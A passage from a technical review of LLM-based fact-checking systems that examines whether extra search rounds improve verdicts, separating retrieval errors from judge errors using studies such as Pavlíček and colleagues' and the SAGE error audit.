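On 200 claims, Papelo, which asks follow-up questions, gave 150 right verdicts, and a version with all its questions written in advance gave 141. This favours searching in sequence, but only part of the gain came from the follow-up questions. Papelo also used a small, specially trained model to write its first question, while GPT-4o wrote all the questions in the other version. When GPT-4o wrote the first question in both, the score was 144 to 141, a difference that could easily be chance.

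Follow-up questions had a larger effect on the quality of the evidence. The competition's score counts a claim only if the verdict is right and the questions and answers resemble those of human fact-checkers. When GPT-4o wrote every question, follow-ups raised this score from 0.340 to 0.385, or from 68 claims to 77. An evaluator that has to justify its verdicts to people might benefit from follow-ups even if they hardly change its accuracy.

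Malon also tested having the system stop asking questions once the model had decided. The system then gave 149 right verdicts, one fewer than when it went on to ask reworded questions. But when it kept the model's early decision instead of asking for a new verdict at the end, the number fell to 141. On these claims, judging the collected evidence again helped much more than collecting more evidence on questions the system had already asked.

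*DEFAME* (2024) also reports a result in favour of follow-up searches. Its fact-checker, which can retrieve both text and images, did notably worse when limited to a single pass than when it could return for more evidence, especially on the MOCHEG dataset. The single-pass version lost both the extra evidence and the chance to build on earlier findings, so this comparison, unlike Malon's, does not separate the effects of the two.

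### Rounds, queries or results

The number of results per query can matter even when the system chooses how many searches to run. Tian and colleagues gave their checker two, five or ten results per query, with PolitiFact blocked as a source. Macro-F1 rose from 56.5% to 58.7% to 60.3% with GPT-3.5, and from 63.7% to 64.7% to 66.9% with a version of GPT-4. Both models improved at each step, but the 95% intervals extend 3 to 7 points on each side, so neither rise is conclusive.

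This trend seems to conflict with the idea that more results distract the judge. But in this system, GPT-3.5 summarised the results before the main model saw them, which may have removed much of the irrelevant text that SAFE would pass straight to its judge.

Sorting the studies by what they varied makes it easier to see which ones bear on a budget of rounds:

| What varied | Study | What changed with it | Outcome |
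|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, from one to six | Sallami and Aïmeur | Total results | Better up to three, then flat |
| Rounds, one or several | *DEFAME* | Total evidence | Several were better |
| Rounds, one or up to two | Usmanova and colleagues | Passages, from three to eight | Six claims gained of 63, two lost of 55 |
| Required rounds, none to two | Xie and colleagues | Wording of the prompt | More true claims rejected |
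| Web queries, five or at most one | Zhao and colleagues | Wikipedia, titles, results per query, models | At most one was better, by 38 facts of 786 |
| Queries written in sequence or in advance | Malon | Writer of the first question, in the main comparison | Sequence better by nine claims of 200, or by three like for like |
| Results per query, from two to ten | Tian and colleagues | Little else | Slightly better with more, but uncertain |

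A developer can't simply count these outcomes for or against three rounds. BAFE succeeded with one query, but it had already consulted Wikipedia, so its result doesn't show that one round of SAGE would be enough. Checking whether verdicts that took more searches were more often right wouldn't settle the question either. In Tian and colleagues' system, GPT-3.5 made an average of 1.4 searches before a wrong verdict and 1.2 before a right one, probably because difficult claims prompt more searching.

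Of these studies, only Sallami and Aïmeur's raised the number of rounds beyond three within a single system. Its results support three as a sensible maximum for a checker that can stop early, but they don't show the drop at four rounds that Badshah and colleagues reported.

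## Are wrong verdicts caused by missing evidence or by the judge?

The studies so far compared accuracy before and after extra searching, which doesn't show why an extra search helped or failed to help. A wrong verdict is a retrieval error if the search never found the evidence that settles the claim, and a judgement error if the judge had that evidence and still judged wrongly. Another round of searching might repair a retrieval error, but finding the same evidence again won't repair a judgement error. In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues published a study that separates the two by following each claim's evidence from the collection to the verdict.

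### How the study traced the evidence

The study used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, a set of claims derived from Wikipedia; 93 from FEVER 2.0, its deliberately harder successor; and 100 from AVeriTeC. Human annotators had recorded evidence for 228 of them, so the researchers could check whether that evidence reached the judge. The other 65 are Wikipedia claims whose correct verdict is "not enough information".

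The same small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, ran the searches and judged the results. Extra searches could change which passages the judge read, but it read at most eight however many searches a method made. In SAGE and most of the comparisons in the previous section, by contrast, more rounds also gave the judge more to read.

Pavlíček and colleagues compared five ways of searching:

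- Single pass searches once, with the claim as the query.
- The gate searches, asks the model whether the packet is sufficient and, if it isn't, searches for the missing fact. It runs three rounds at most.
- The question ledger writes up to three questions about the claim and searches for each. It then makes up to three follow-up searches for questions that are still open.
- The dependency controller uses the answer to one question in the next. To check where a company's founder was born, it must first find the founder's name and a quotation that confirms it.
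- The tool agent chooses each step itself and can search up to six times.

Each method except the dependency controller ran on two kinds of collection. The small collections held little besides the annotated evidence: 46 passages for all the FEVER claims, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and one to ten of the annotators' questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. The full collections held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, 72,768 archived web documents. Almost any search of a small collection finds the evidence, so most errors there have some other cause.

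The table gives accuracy on the small collections, then on the full ones.

| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 81% → 62% | 74% → 57% | 65% → 36% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Gate | 81% → 65% | 69% → 56% | 65% → 34% | 2.1–2.7 |
| Question ledger | 81% → 63% | 70% → 57% | 64% → 37% | 4.4–4.6 |
| Dependency controller | 67%, small only | 52%, small only | 45%, small only | 7.9–9.8 |
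| Tool agent | 80% → 66% | 67% → 52% | 65% → 42% | 4.3–10.9 |

The AVeriTeC scores look worse when compared with a system that always answers "refuted", which would score 66% because two-thirds of the claims are false.

### When the evidence was easy to find

On the small collections, one search gave the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The other methods made two to nine times as many model calls but were not consistently more accurate, because there was almost no evidence left to find.

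The gate's extra searching usually didn't change what the judge read. For 273 of the 293 claims, the judge's final instructions and evidence were identical to those in single pass. The gate and the ledger together changed whether 22 verdicts were right, but in 21 of those cases the judge had received the same text as in single pass. Nearly all of these changes therefore came from variation between runs, not from searching.

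The dependency controller did worse by 14 to 23 percentage points, partly because of the scoring. The controller needs a long series of correctly formatted replies, and the researchers counted a claim as wrong if any step failed, even though the judge still gave a verdict. A larger model might handle the format better.

Single pass was wrong on 78 claims, and the judge had complete evidence for 56 of them. That share is a poor guide to how often judgement errors occur in ordinary use, because the small collections were designed to remove retrieval errors. But this judge still made many mistakes with near-perfect retrieval.

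### Who decided to abstain?

The most common of these mistakes was unnecessary abstention. For 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, the system answered "not enough information", and in 33 of those cases the packet held all the annotated evidence. A developer who saw only the final verdicts would probably conclude that the system needed to search more.

The judge can also give a wrong verdict when the search has found the right evidence, as it did for the FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours exactly those contributions. The judge marked the sentence as refuting the claim and concluded the same in its written reasoning, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field.

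A program then checked the reply. This system allows a verdict of "supported" only if the judge has marked at least one passage as supporting the claim. The judge had marked none, so the program changed the verdict to "not enough information". A second search could at best have found the same sentence again.

Rules like this one overturned the judge's verdict in 18 of the 33 cases. In the other 15, the judge itself abstained.

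| What led to the abstention | Claims |
|---|---|
| Rule: a check on who said what withheld the verdict | 8 |
| Rule: the verdict contradicted the judge's own reasoning | 5 |
| Rule: the judge had marked no single passage as clearly agreeing with its verdict | 3 |
| Rule: the judge declared a conflict without clear passages on both sides | 2 |
| Judge: would not infer the verdict from an incompatible fact | 5 |
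| Judge: would not treat a claim's satirical or invented origin as refuting it | 4 |
| Judge: did not do a calculation or make an evaluation | 4 |
| Judge: did not resolve an unusual phrase | 2 |

The split between 18 and 15 comes directly from the saved replies. The finer categories are less certain, because the AI model Claude proposed them and no person checked them independently.

The check on who said what did the most harm. It runs whenever a claim contains any of a list of reporting words, even if the claim isn't about what someone said. In a claim about the share of revenue that "goes to states" in Nigeria, the program treated "states" as a verb. Across all claims, this check withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were right. On AVeriTeC, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

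SAGE has no such rules, so the 18 overturned verdicts have no direct counterpart there. But any judge that writes an explanation and a separate verdict could still contradict itself. In all five cases like Labor Day, taking the verdict from the judge's own marks on the passages would have given the right answer without more searches.

In one case, the judge abstained on a claim that a film was a horror film because the evidence described it as science fiction without explicitly ruling out horror. A film can be both, so this caution had some basis, but the annotators inferred that the claim was false. In such cases, another search could help if it found a page that stated the point outright, but telling the judge which inferences it may draw would be more direct.

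### Other judges with the same evidence

Several models make these errors. Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same packets to ten judges from eight model families, with between 9 and 122 billion parameters. Each judge abstained on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and the 9-billion-parameter model abstained least. Across the ten judges, 391 of the 476 abstentions were the judges' own decisions. Eight judges also contradicted themselves at least once in the same way as in the Labor Day reply. The researchers had not checked whether these packets were complete, so some of the abstentions may have been reasonable.

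In a companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 300 other AVeriTeC claims. Each evidence packet contained the annotated evidence, mixed with passages about other claims. The 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on 156. The larger model was slightly more accurate when it reached a decision (81% against 75%), but it answered "not enough information" more often (151 times against 93).

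Judges can also err in the other direction, by too rarely giving the verdicts for conflicting or insufficient evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found this after giving judges the annotators' evidence for 285 AVeriTeC claims, more than half of which had conflicting evidence. Very small models can fail to use the evidence at all. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 failures in which the model had received a passage containing the answer. The most frequent failure, even with 7 billion parameters, was a reply that had no meaningful overlap with the passage.

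### When the evidence was hard to find

On the full collections, single-pass accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. None of the methods that searched more recovered the loss. The next table sorts the single-pass errors by how far the annotated evidence got.

| | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
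| The collection held it, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but part of it did not reach the packet | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| The judge had complete evidence and was still wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Wikipedia claims that should have ended in "not enough information" | 16 | 51 |

One further error on the full collections has no row, because its annotations cite no web page.

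Of the 142 wrong verdicts on the full collections, only the 28 in the second row, about a fifth, are clear cases where a better search of the same collection could have found the missing evidence. This count is not exact, because a page that the annotators never cited may also settle a claim. Single pass was right on 23 of the 60 AVeriTeC claims for which the collection lacked at least one cited page.

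On Wikipedia, the loss had little to do with missing evidence. Almost all of it came from claims on which the judge should have abstained. When single pass moved from the small collection to the full one, the number of these claims it handled correctly fell from 24 to 6 of 34 on FEVER and from 25 to 8 of 31 on FEVER 2.0. On claims that had evidence, the number barely changed, from 57 to 56 of 66 on FEVER and from 44 to 45 of 62 on FEVER 2.0.

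Abstaining was easy with the small collections, because they contained nothing on the subject of 39 of these 65 claims. The whole of Wikipedia has pages on nearly every subject, and after reading them the judge usually gave a verdict of "supported" or "refuted". Those verdicts made up 48 of its 51 errors on these claims. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports the same tendency in question answering, where models abstained less once they had retrieved text, and often answered wrongly when that text was insufficient. Another round of searching is a poor remedy for this kind of error, because if no passage settles the claim, it can only add more related text.

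Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages justified those 48 verdicts, so some of them may have been reasonable. The fall measures disagreement with the dataset's labels, which may be incomplete.

AVeriTeC shows a more familiar retrieval problem. With full collections instead of small ones, single pass correctly refuted 20 of the 66 false claims, down from 42. Only 39 claims had collections containing every page the annotators cited, and single pass got all of those pages into the packet for six of them. The judge also had to work from extracts of web pages, whereas in the small collections it read answers that annotators had written with the verdict in mind. The 29-point loss therefore reflects both a harder search and evidence that was harder to read.

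### What the extra searches achieved

On the full collections, there was evidence left for a second search to find. Single pass failed to find complete evidence for 19 of the 128 Wikipedia claims that had it. The gate completed the evidence for only one of those 19. The ledger completed it for five but lost it for two other claims.

If all five claims had changed from a wrong verdict to a right one, accuracy across the 193 Wikipedia claims would have risen by only 2.6 points. That is roughly the most the ledger could gain by finding annotated evidence. Some of those verdicts may have been right already, because a judge can often reach the right verdict from partial evidence.

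The ledger gave the judge a different evidence packet than single pass did for about four in five claims. But across the three datasets, it corrected 18 wrong verdicts and made 16 correct ones wrong. The gate corrected five and made five wrong.

The tool agent scored 4 points above single pass on FEVER, 6 above on AVeriTeC and 5 below on FEVER 2.0, with 26 repairs and 21 damages in all. Its packets contained complete evidence for fewer claims than those of single pass, partly because it dropped evidence it had already found, so its advantage does not seem to have come from finding more of the annotators' evidence. Much of the advantage came from claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence, which the agent labelled correctly more often.

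### How much the verdicts varied by themselves

Differences of a few points are hard to interpret in this study because the judge was not fully consistent. Pavlíček and colleagues ran single pass on the small collections twice, with temperature 0 and the same random seed. In 293 cases the judge received exactly the same request both times, yet it gave a different verdict in 20 of them. Seven right verdicts became wrong and four wrong ones became right, so the number correct fell by only three.

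On the full collections, 32 verdicts changed between two runs, and accuracy changed by 4 points on FEVER, 5 on FEVER 2.0 and 2 on AVeriTeC. These changes are about as large as the tool agent's gains and losses. The researchers suspect that the server's reuse of stored computations contributed, but they did not establish the cause.

The same could be true of SAGE. Its scores did not change when Badshah and colleagues reran it, but individual verdicts could have changed in ways that cancelled out. Only comparing the individual verdicts would rule that out.

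The number of claims also limits what the study could detect. If an extra search changes ten verdicts out of a hundred, at least nine of those changes must go the same way for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If it changes twenty, at least fifteen must. A method that truly raised accuracy by two or three points could easily have shown no gain.

To reduce the variation, Pavlíček and colleagues later repeated the full-collection tests with settings that kept one copy of the model loaded throughout. The judge then gave much steadier verdicts on identical requests, and a small benefit from the gate appeared:

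| Against single pass, all three datasets | Repairs | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 7 | 1 |
| Question ledger | 21 | 19 |
| Tool agent | 34 | 24 |

The gate gained 1 point on FEVER, 4 on FEVER 2.0 and 1 on AVeriTeC. Chance would produce a split as uneven as seven to one about 7% of the time, so the gain is plausible but not certain. This is the study's best sign that an extra round can help when evidence is hard to find, but the gain is far smaller than the 17 to 29 points lost with the full collections. The gate also made more than twice as many model calls as single pass.

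The researchers had already used all 293 claims while developing the system, and nobody knows whether that favoured single pass or the longer searches. They therefore tested single pass and the tool agent on 714 new Wikipedia claims. The agent corrected 75 of single pass's wrong verdicts but got 86 wrong that single pass had right. This left it 1.5 percentage points behind, with a 95% interval from 5.2 points behind to 2.1 ahead, so the agent is unlikely to offer a large benefit on Wikipedia claims. But the new test left out the gate and the ledger, and it included no AVeriTeC claims, where the agent had looked most promising.

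A separate test in the companion study supports the same conclusion. The system searched archived web pages for evidence on 100 AVeriTeC claims, and its judge was right on 50. Pavlíček and colleagues then had the system search once more and give a second verdict. This tripled the number of model calls, but no verdict changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The judge was weak, since answering "refuted" every time would have been right on 66 claims, and the researchers thought poor pages might be the cause. If so, the extra search did not find better ones.

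All of these search tests used the 9-billion-parameter model and closed collections. A stronger model might write better follow-up queries, and an evaluator searching the open web can reach pages that no fixed collection contains.

### Do other studies blame the search or the judge?

Usmanova and colleagues call retrieval the main bottleneck. When they replaced retrieved evidence with the annotators' evidence, the accuracy of two older Llama models rose by 14 to 22 points on each of four datasets. A perfect search would produce that gain, but another round of imperfect search may add much less. In their test on AVeriTeC, letting the model search again worked better than a single search but far worse than giving it the annotators' evidence.

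Studies of search agents, which answer difficult questions through long series of searches, have more directly conflicting results. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on 830 questions with a fixed collection of documents. They attributed a failure to missing evidence if the agent never found a document sufficient to derive the answer. This was the case for 52% to 64% of the failures of five agents and 48% for the sixth. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, examined 1,243 failures by eight agents and attributed only 22.8% to missing evidence.

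Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the two studies counted failures. Liang and colleagues gave each failure one cause, the earliest error that set the agent on the wrong path. If an agent settled too early on a wrong candidate, that could be counted as the cause even if it also never found the right document. They also report that the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25% of the failures. In the other 75%, it may have appeared in different words, but in many cases it was probably missing. The two studies may therefore have seen fairly similar behaviour and classified it differently.

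The studies agree more on the effect of additional searching. In the experiment by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, agents found most of their useful evidence early. Their failed attempts were about two to three times as long as their successful ones, and the additional searches rarely found what was missing. All six agents used the same search engine, but the average share of sufficient documents they found ranged from 52% to 79%. The wording of their queries must explain much of this range, because the agent that searched most found the smallest share.

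Liang and colleagues found that missing evidence accounted for 29% to 33% of failures among agents that searched little and 16% to 19% among those that searched a lot. They conclude that more searching moves failures to later steps without removing them. The shares alone can't establish that, because when one cause becomes rarer, the others make up a larger share of the remaining failures even if the total has fallen.

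A judge has an easier search than these agents because it already has an answer to check, but it still makes both kinds of error. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues describe verdicts that were still wrong after a search, sometimes because the snippets lacked the fact that would settle the question and sometimes even though the snippets contained it.

### Which errors another round can repair

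Another round of searching can correct a wrong verdict by supplying missing evidence only if the packet lacks something the judge needs, a source the search engine can reach contains it, and the new query finds that source. The new passage must then make it into the packet, and the judge must read it correctly.

A developer can test this by taking a sample of wrong verdicts, finding the decisive evidence by hand and giving it to the judge without any searching. If the verdict stays wrong, the problem is the judge, its instructions or any rules applied to its reply, and more rounds of searching are unlikely to help. If the verdict becomes right, the evidence the judge first received was probably incomplete, and the developer can run another round to see whether the system finds what was missing. Running each case more than once helps distinguish the effect of the added evidence from the judge's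 ordinary inconsistency.

The test would be useful for SAGE's results on HotpotQA, where about 45 of 300 verdicts were still wrong after three rounds. A fourth round might be worth running if most of the evidence packets for those wrong verdicts lacked a fact that a better query could find, but it would correct few verdicts if most packets already contained the necessary facts.

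## How can more evidence turn a right verdict into a wrong one?

The text added by another round of searching can turn a right verdict into a wrong one in several ways. It may repeat a misleading snippet, be irrelevant to the question, or contradict better evidence. It also makes the evidence packet longer, and if the packet has a size limit, it may push out the passage that settled the claim. It can also lead the judge to give a verdict on a question that has no answer.

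Controlled experiments have isolated only some of these effects. Related but useless documents lowered the accuracy of most models in one test, and extra length lowers the accuracy of small models even when it adds no content. Access to search also makes most models slightly less likely to abstain. The evidence for repetition, topic drift, conflict and displacement consists of examples and error counts. The controlled experiments tested models that solve problems or answer questions, so they show what could happen to a judge but don't establish what happened to SAGE at four rounds.

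To show that extra evidence caused an error, researchers have to check that the same judge gets the same case right with less evidence. Even then, some changes in verdict will be noise, because a judge can give different verdicts on identical requests, as happened in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues.

### What went wrong in 100 of SAGE's errors

Badshah and colleagues randomly sampled 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the majority of the annotators. They read each case and assigned a cause to the disagreement.

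| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 32% | The evidence was accurate, but the judge misread it or drew the wrong conclusion |
| Misunderstood question | 23% | The queries missed what the question was asking |
| Incomplete evidence | 15% | The searches did not find enough |
| Hallucination | 13% | The evidence was unclear, and the judge fell back on its own knowledge and invented support |
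| Conflicting evidence | 7% | The judge gave too much weight to the wrong source |

The shares add up to 90%, and Badshah and colleagues don't explain the other 10%.

The listed causes don't include too much evidence. The closest is conflicting evidence, which accounts for only 7% of the errors. Incomplete evidence, the opposite problem, accounts for twice as many. But too much evidence could still contribute to errors in the other categories. For example, a judge may misread an accurate source because the text around it is distracting.

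One way to test whether extra evidence caused any of the 32 reasoning errors would be to give the judge only the evidence from the first round and count how many verdicts become right. Badshah and colleagues looked only at the outcome after three rounds, so none of the 100 cases is a known example of a verdict that was right until SAGE searched again.

### When the same snippet keeps coming back

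Zhao and colleagues give an example in which repetition may have misled the judge. SAFE, the fact-checker that runs five searches on every fact, was checking the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. Its searches kept returning the same line from the film database IMDb, "75 wins & 50 nominations", followed by the words "Academy Awards, USA". The 50 nominations are a total for all awards, but SAFE's judge counted them as Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim.

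Reading the same report again gives no new reason to believe it. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and a source that is right 80% of the time reports that it is true. The probability rises to 80%. If three such sources make their errors independently and all report that the claim is true, the probability rises to 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%. Three copies of one report leave it at 80%, because if the original is wrong, so are the copies. A judge that mistook the copies for separate sources would put the chance of error at 1 in 65 when it is 1 in 5.

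Copies are hard to spot when they come from different sites, such as newspapers that print the same agency report. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE has no way to discount several sources that agree on a wrong claim. Its memory can also make one page look like several. A page that turns up in all three rounds can shape three summaries and three reflections, and the judge may not be able to tell that all six come from one source. Pavlíček and colleagues' system removes duplicate passages before it fills the packet, which helps with exact copies but not with different pages that rely on the same original.

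But the *City of God* case doesn't prove that repetition caused the error. BAFE, the system that searches the web at most once per fact, received the same misleading line as its first result. It also received a Wikipedia snippet about four nominations at the 76th Academy Awards and a trade magazine's report of "four key Oscar nominations". Its judge accepted the claim. The SAFE results that Zhao and colleagues print include neither the snippet nor the report. SAFE may have failed because it lacked that evidence, in which case one copy of the misleading line might have been enough to cause the error.

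Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing a judge the line once and then five times, with the rest of the packet unchanged. Zhao and colleagues compared two whole systems instead, so their results don't isolate the effect of repetition.

### When later queries leave the subject

Topic drift means that later queries move away from the question. SAGE seems vulnerable to it because it builds each new query on the previous one and on its own reflections. Badshah and colleagues looked for drift in the same 100 errors by labelling every query by hand. They excluded one third-round query because the annotators could not agree on its label, leaving 299 queries.

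| Queries | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | 77 | 69 | 70 |
| Partly useful | 15 | 25 | 22 |
| Off topic | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The number of off-topic queries stayed about the same from round to round, so SAGE did not drift steadily. The number of fully on-topic queries fell from 77 to 69 after the first round, while the number of partly useful ones rose, so later queries were a little less focused but rarely left the subject. At most 13 of the 100 errors involved an off-topic query in round two or three, and some of those verdicts were probably wrong for other reasons.

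The counts also weaken the idea that off-topic queries caused the dip at two rounds, since the second round had the fewest off-topic queries. Adding the partly useful queries makes the second round the worst, with 31 against 23 in the first. But the third round had only slightly fewer, at 29, so it's unclear how it could have reversed the dip.

This audit stops at three rounds, so it can't show whether drift causes the fall at four. It also covers only wrong verdicts. If drift were just as common in cases that SAGE judged correctly, drift would be a poor explanation for the errors.

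Some errors came from the reverse of drift, where SAGE stuck to a wrong reading of the question. One question was when the Royal Liverpool Hospital opened, referring to the 1978 building. The answer under test was 2022, when the hospital reopened after redevelopment. SAGE searched repeatedly but never settled on the right building, and its verdict was wrong.

Irrelevant results could also do harm because the judge's instructions are to give priority to the reflections and its own knowledge when the evidence is irrelevant. An unhelpful search may therefore lead the judge to rely on the knowledge that searching was supposed to replace. In one of the hallucination cases, the judge concluded that Sarah Michelle Gellar, who appeared in *Scream 2*, had starred in the sitcom *Roseanne*, although nothing it had read supported this. That case shows how the judge can go wrong without useful evidence,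 but not that irrelevant evidence made it abandon a right verdict.

### Passages that are close but useless

An unrelated passage may do less harm than one that is on or near the topic but doesn't settle the question. Researchers call the second kind a distractor. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which distractors made a model's answers worse but random passages did not. It also confirms another earlier finding, that irrelevant passages from a strong search system cause more mistakes than those from a weak one. This is probably because the strong system's irrelevant passages look more like evidence.

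*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of the number of documents separately from the amount of text. It uses 2,417 questions that each require facts from several documents. Each question comes with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, of which two to four contain the necessary facts and the rest are on related subjects.

Levy and colleagues removed some or all of the useless paragraphs and lengthened the remaining ones with more text from the same Wikipedia pages to keep the total length the same. The useful facts stayed in roughly the same positions. If only length mattered, the models should have done equally well with any number of documents.

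The researchers tested a large and a small version of each of three models from 2024. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 scored 5% to 10% better with fewer documents, though the effect was weaker in the small versions. Qwen2 did about equally well with any number. When the researchers replaced the related paragraphs with random ones, the large models improved as the number of documents rose. More documents therefore hurt only when they were related to the subject.

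All the models did much better when they read only the paragraphs with the necessary facts. That comparison changes both length and content, so it doesn't show which matters more.

This is good evidence that near misses can do harm, and it covers numbers of documents similar to SAGE's. SAGE fetches up to nine snippets in three rounds, or twelve in four. Levy and colleagues tested sets of 8, 10, 15 and 20 documents, as well as the smallest sets of two to four.

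But SAGE's judge reads summaries, which could weaken this effect by leaving out the useless snippets, or strengthen it by working them into a neat paragraph where they look as trustworthy as the real evidence. Badshah and colleagues did not measure how often each happens.

### When sources disagree

In the seven cases of conflicting evidence, Badshah and colleagues observed that SAGE's judge sometimes relied too heavily on earlier sources and sometimes failed to weigh the sources properly. SAGE's append-only memory may contribute to this, because the judge reads an error in the first summary before any later correction.

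A preference for early sources would be easy to test by reversing the order of the summaries and checking whether the verdicts change. Badshah and colleagues don't report such a test, and seven cases are too few to establish a general tendency. If judges prefer early sources, that preference should also protect a right verdict when the misleading source arrives late. The preference would then be a weak explanation for the fall at four rounds, because the fourth round's evidence comes last.

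A judge often needs conflicting evidence. SAGE could reject the outdated answer about the last perfect game in baseball only because it found a source that contradicted that answer. A new source harms the verdict when it is wrong or concerns a slightly different question, and the judge believes it over a better source.

Errors caused by conflicting evidence can be hard to distinguish from errors caused by faulty reasoning. In one case that Badshah and colleagues count as a reasoning error, the question was who first achieved communication by wireless telegraphy. According to the evidence, Guglielmo Marconi developed the first practical system, but others, including Jagadish Chandra Bose, may have demonstrated the technique earlier. The judge concluded that Marconi was first. Another search could have reinforced this mistake by finding more pages with the popular account, or helped correct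 it by finding one that explained the difference between the first demonstration and the first practical system.

### Is the packet simply too long?

Badshah and colleagues also suggest that performance suffers because the context window fills up. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the experiment on rounds, has a window of 128,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

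Their own prices show that the packet came nowhere near this limit. A three-round evaluation costs about $0.0043. Three web searches at $1 per thousand account for $0.0030 of that, which leaves about $0.0013 for the language model. GPT-4o-mini costs $0.15 per million input tokens, so the model can have read at most

$0.0013 / ($0.15 / 1,000,000) ≈ 8,700 tokens

in all ten calls together. The real number must be lower, because this calculation treats the text that the model writes as free. In fact, each output token costs four times as much as an input token.

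The average call therefore had fewer than 870 input tokens. Even if the final judge had received all 8,700, they would have filled only about 7% of its window. A fourth round adds one more summary and reflection, so a full window can't explain the fall.

A small judge may run out of space for the evidence. Badshah and colleagues also tried Mistral 7B as the judge, and they report that its limited context window cut off some of the accumulated text on HotpotQA. The experiment with four rounds used a different model.

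A long input could still do harm well before it fills the context window. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models could often solve and put filler between the facts and the question. To check whether models could still find the facts, they separately asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to recite each problem word for word.

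The small models could still recite most of the problems when the filler was essays, but they solved fewer of them. The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so the models could not take any of it into account. The only difference from the short version was then the distance between the facts and the question. The table shows how far accuracy fell with masked filler, in percentage points.

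| | Llama: no filler | Llama: 3,750 tokens | Llama: 30,000 tokens | Mistral: no filler | Mistral: 3,750 tokens | Mistral: 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97.0% | −11.0 | −50.0 | 66.0% | −5.0 | −34.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | −1.7 | −19.6 | 64.5% | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | −11.3 | −21.1 | 53.8% | −4.7 | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3% | −5.5 | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.3 | −7.9 |

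When Du and colleagues put the blank spaces in front of everything, so that the facts were right next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Distance from the facts therefore doesn't fully explain the drop either. For these two models, the experiments convincingly separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, a larger model. With 7,500 blank tokens, it lost 7 points on school mathematics, 2 on the multiple-choice questions, and none on the other two tasks. With 30,000, its largest loss was still 7 points. Gemini 2.0 lost 11 points on programming with 7,500 blank tokens but only 2 with 30,000, so length alone doesn't explain its results.

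In one of the examples, a model had to work out x3 from three facts: x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 blank spaces, the model wrote that x2 equals 100. Three steps later, it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not give an answer. A judge that made the same mistake would abstain even though it had just stated the decisive fact.

Du and colleagues did not test GPT-4o-mini or any judging task, so their results can't be used to estimate SAGE's loss. But adding 3,750 tokens of filler lowered the small models' scores by only 2 to 11 points, and one more summary and reflection are probably much shorter than that. This suggests that length had little to do with SAGE's fall at four rounds.

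SAGE's summaries may also protect its judge. Du and colleagues found that models did better if they first copied out the relevant facts, then solved the problem from the copy alone. This raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7% when the prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler. Summarising each round's results before judging works in a similar way, as long as the summary keeps the relevant facts.

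### When a new passage takes an old one's place

Some systems limit how much evidence the judge can read. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the judge read at most eight passages and 16,000 characters. After every search, the system chose again from all the passages it had found, based on how well each matched the original claim. A new passage could therefore replace one it had chosen earlier.

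Pavlíček and colleagues explain their system with an invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Proving it takes three passages, which state that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. The passage about Alder doesn't mention Acme or its founder, so it matches the claim poorly. If another search found several more pages about Acme, they could easily rank above it. The judge would then have more text about Acme but no way to connect Mira's birthplace with France.

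Their tool agent, which chose its own searches, lost evidence in practice. On the full collections, it found complete evidence for 107 claims but left part of it out of the final packet for 18 of them. The packet kept all the evidence for 43 of 48 such claims on FEVER, 42 of 50 on FEVER 2.0, and 4 of 9 on AVeriTeC.

The agent picked the passages for the final packet and may have left some out because it misjudged their importance, so these losses don't show that new passages pushed out old ones. Selection can lose evidence even after a single search. Single pass found complete evidence for nine AVeriTeC claims, but the packet contained all of it for only six.

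Nor did the agent's losses clearly make it less accurate overall, since it did better than single pass on two of the three datasets. The later test on 714 new Wikipedia claims gives a better idea of the cost:

| | Single pass | Tool agent |
|---|---|---|
| Packets with complete evidence | 309 | 233 |
| Right verdicts on supported or refuted claims | 331 | 297 |
| Right verdicts on "not enough information" claims | 67 | 90 |

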